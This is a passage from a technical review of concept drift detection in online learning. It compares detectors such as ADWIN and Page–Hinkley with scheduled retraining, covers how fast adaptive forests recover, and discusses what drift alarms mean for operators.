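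The threshold rule wasted between two-thirds and three-quarters of its retrainings on noise before the drift. ADWIN retrained too little, using only 30% of its allowance under gradual drift. The schedule therefore did better partly because it retrained more often, an advantage that shrinks if unused retrainings save money. Alarms did better than the schedule when two concepts alternated every 1,000 examples, since a schedule matches those switches only by luck, but the difference could be due to chance.

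A detector designed for one kind of error may not work on another. *AdaptLSTM* (2026) describes a neural network that forecasts cloud workloads and updates only when its own detector raises an alarm. The network did no better with ADWIN, DDM or Page–Hinkley in place of that detector than it did with no updates, because the three did not respond to the forecasting errors. Updating every five steps, without any detector, worked about as well as updating when the purpose-built detector raised an alarm.

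Retraining clearly helps on some streams. In *Concept Drift Detection and Adaptive Retraining of Malware Classification Models* (2026), the worst periodically retrained classifier averaged 93.3%, while the best classifier that was never retrained averaged 84.2%. But this comparison doesn't test whether retraining when an alarm fires works better than retraining on a fixed schedule.

Dasari's result for continual updates comes from a linear model with immediate labels, and it probably doesn't extend to trees. Gradient descent can move a linear boundary to fit new data, but a basic Hoeffding tree can't undo a split, and Read points out that a lasting change may permanently invalidate the tree. A detector therefore helps predictions most in models that can't revise what they have learned, and after changes that make most of that knowledge wrong.

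### The race between recovery and alarm

When a model recovers quickly from a change, a separate detector that monitors the model's errors can miss it. Minato and colleagues also tested this on simulated financial series with 1,080 known changes. The Page–Hinkley test found 932 of them when paired with a single Hoeffding tree, but none when paired with an adaptive random forest.

| Detector | Single Hoeffding tree | Adaptive random forest | Forest without internal detectors |
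|---|---|---|---|
| Page–Hinkley | 932 | 0 | 913 |
| EDDM | 882 | 0 | not reported |
| ADWIN | not reported | 1,063 | 959 |

If a change raises the error rate by Δ and the model takes W examples to recover, the Page–Hinkley sum reaches roughly

(Δ − d) × W

where d is again the test's tolerance. After that the sum falls. An alarm comes in time only if this peak exceeds the threshold λ, so the detector is in a race with the model's recovery.

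Larger changes add more to the sum per example, but the forest also recovers from them faster. Minato and colleagues found that the sum peaked at an average of about 33 when the error rate jumped by 19 to 25 percentage points, and 19 when it jumped by 50. With a tolerance of 0.01, the sum would take about 140 examples to reach the first peak after a 25-point jump, and 39 to reach the second after a 50-point jump, if the error rate stayed at its raised level.

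No single threshold works for every size of change. A threshold of 50 was above the test's average peak for every jump tried, and a version of the test with a fixed reference rate detected fewer than 1% of changes. A threshold of 8 reliably detected jumps above 15 points but raised far too many false alarms once the model made ordinary errors on stable data. For jumps below 12 points, no threshold worked within the researchers' limit on false alarms. Earlier work on SEA could easily miss this problem because the standard changes in SEA raise the error rate by at most 21 points.

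ADWIN isn't subject to this race. These simulations also suited it, because the models made no errors before the change, so even a short burst of errors stood out.

### Why leaf updates are so fast

The adaptive forest recovers mainly through leaf updates, in which new labels gradually outnumber old ones. But after the most severe change, the forest without internal detectors was still about 24 points less accurate, even though its leaves learned in the same way. This gap is puzzling if leaf updates account for nearly all of the recovery.

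The age of the trees may explain this. A leaf that has counted 100 legitimate messages needs 101 spam messages to change its majority, while one that has counted ten needs only 11. The adaptive forest's detectors raise occasional false alarms on stable data, and Minato and colleagues estimate that one of its ten trees is replaced about every 170 examples, so each tree would last about 1,700 examples on average. To measure the effect of leaf updates, they blocked replacements, but only from the moment of the change, so the forest still had these younger trees. The forest without detectors had kept every tree from the start. Minato and colleagues did not test this explanation, but if it is right, internal detectors help predictions partly by preventing leaves from accumulating too much history, even when individual alarms are false.

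### What the alarms tell people

ADWIN was nearly perfect in the simulations but did poorly on real recordings. When paired with the adaptive forest, its F1 score was 0.06 on an insect stream with one gradual change and 0.16 on another with recurring changes. Page–Hinkley raised too many alarms, the opposite of its problem in the simulations. On the stream with one gradual change, it raised 86 alarms when paired with the forest, compared with seven when paired with a single tree. The forest often replaced trees unnecessarily on this noisy stream, and each untrained replacement caused a burst of errors that set off the alarm.

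Slower adaptation doesn't guarantee good alarms either. In *A Framework for Evaluating and Benchmarking Concept Drift Detection Methods*, detectors scored modestly even when paired with a single tree. *What Changed?* (2026) monitored an online logistic model and tried to set each detector to raise no false alarms on stable streams. DDM and EDDM raised false alarms at every setting tried. Page–Hinkley avoided them only at a threshold where it missed every change on SEA, and ADWIN missed 60% of those changes.

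Operators may not know how to respond even to a timely alarm. In the same tests, every error-based detector that met the standard also raised alarms when only the inputs had changed. An operator who took such an alarm to mean that the labelling rules had changed would retrain a model whose rules were still right.

A separate non-adaptive forest, used only as a monitor, removes the race without the 24-point loss in accuracy, but it also needs prompt labels. Ordinary noise can still cause false alarms, as it did for six of the single tree's seven alarms on the insect stream. Minato and colleagues suggest, but have not tested, letting the external detector decide when the forest may replace trees. This design would also have to hold back leaf updates until an alarm, so the forest would keep making avoidable errors while the detector gathered evidence.
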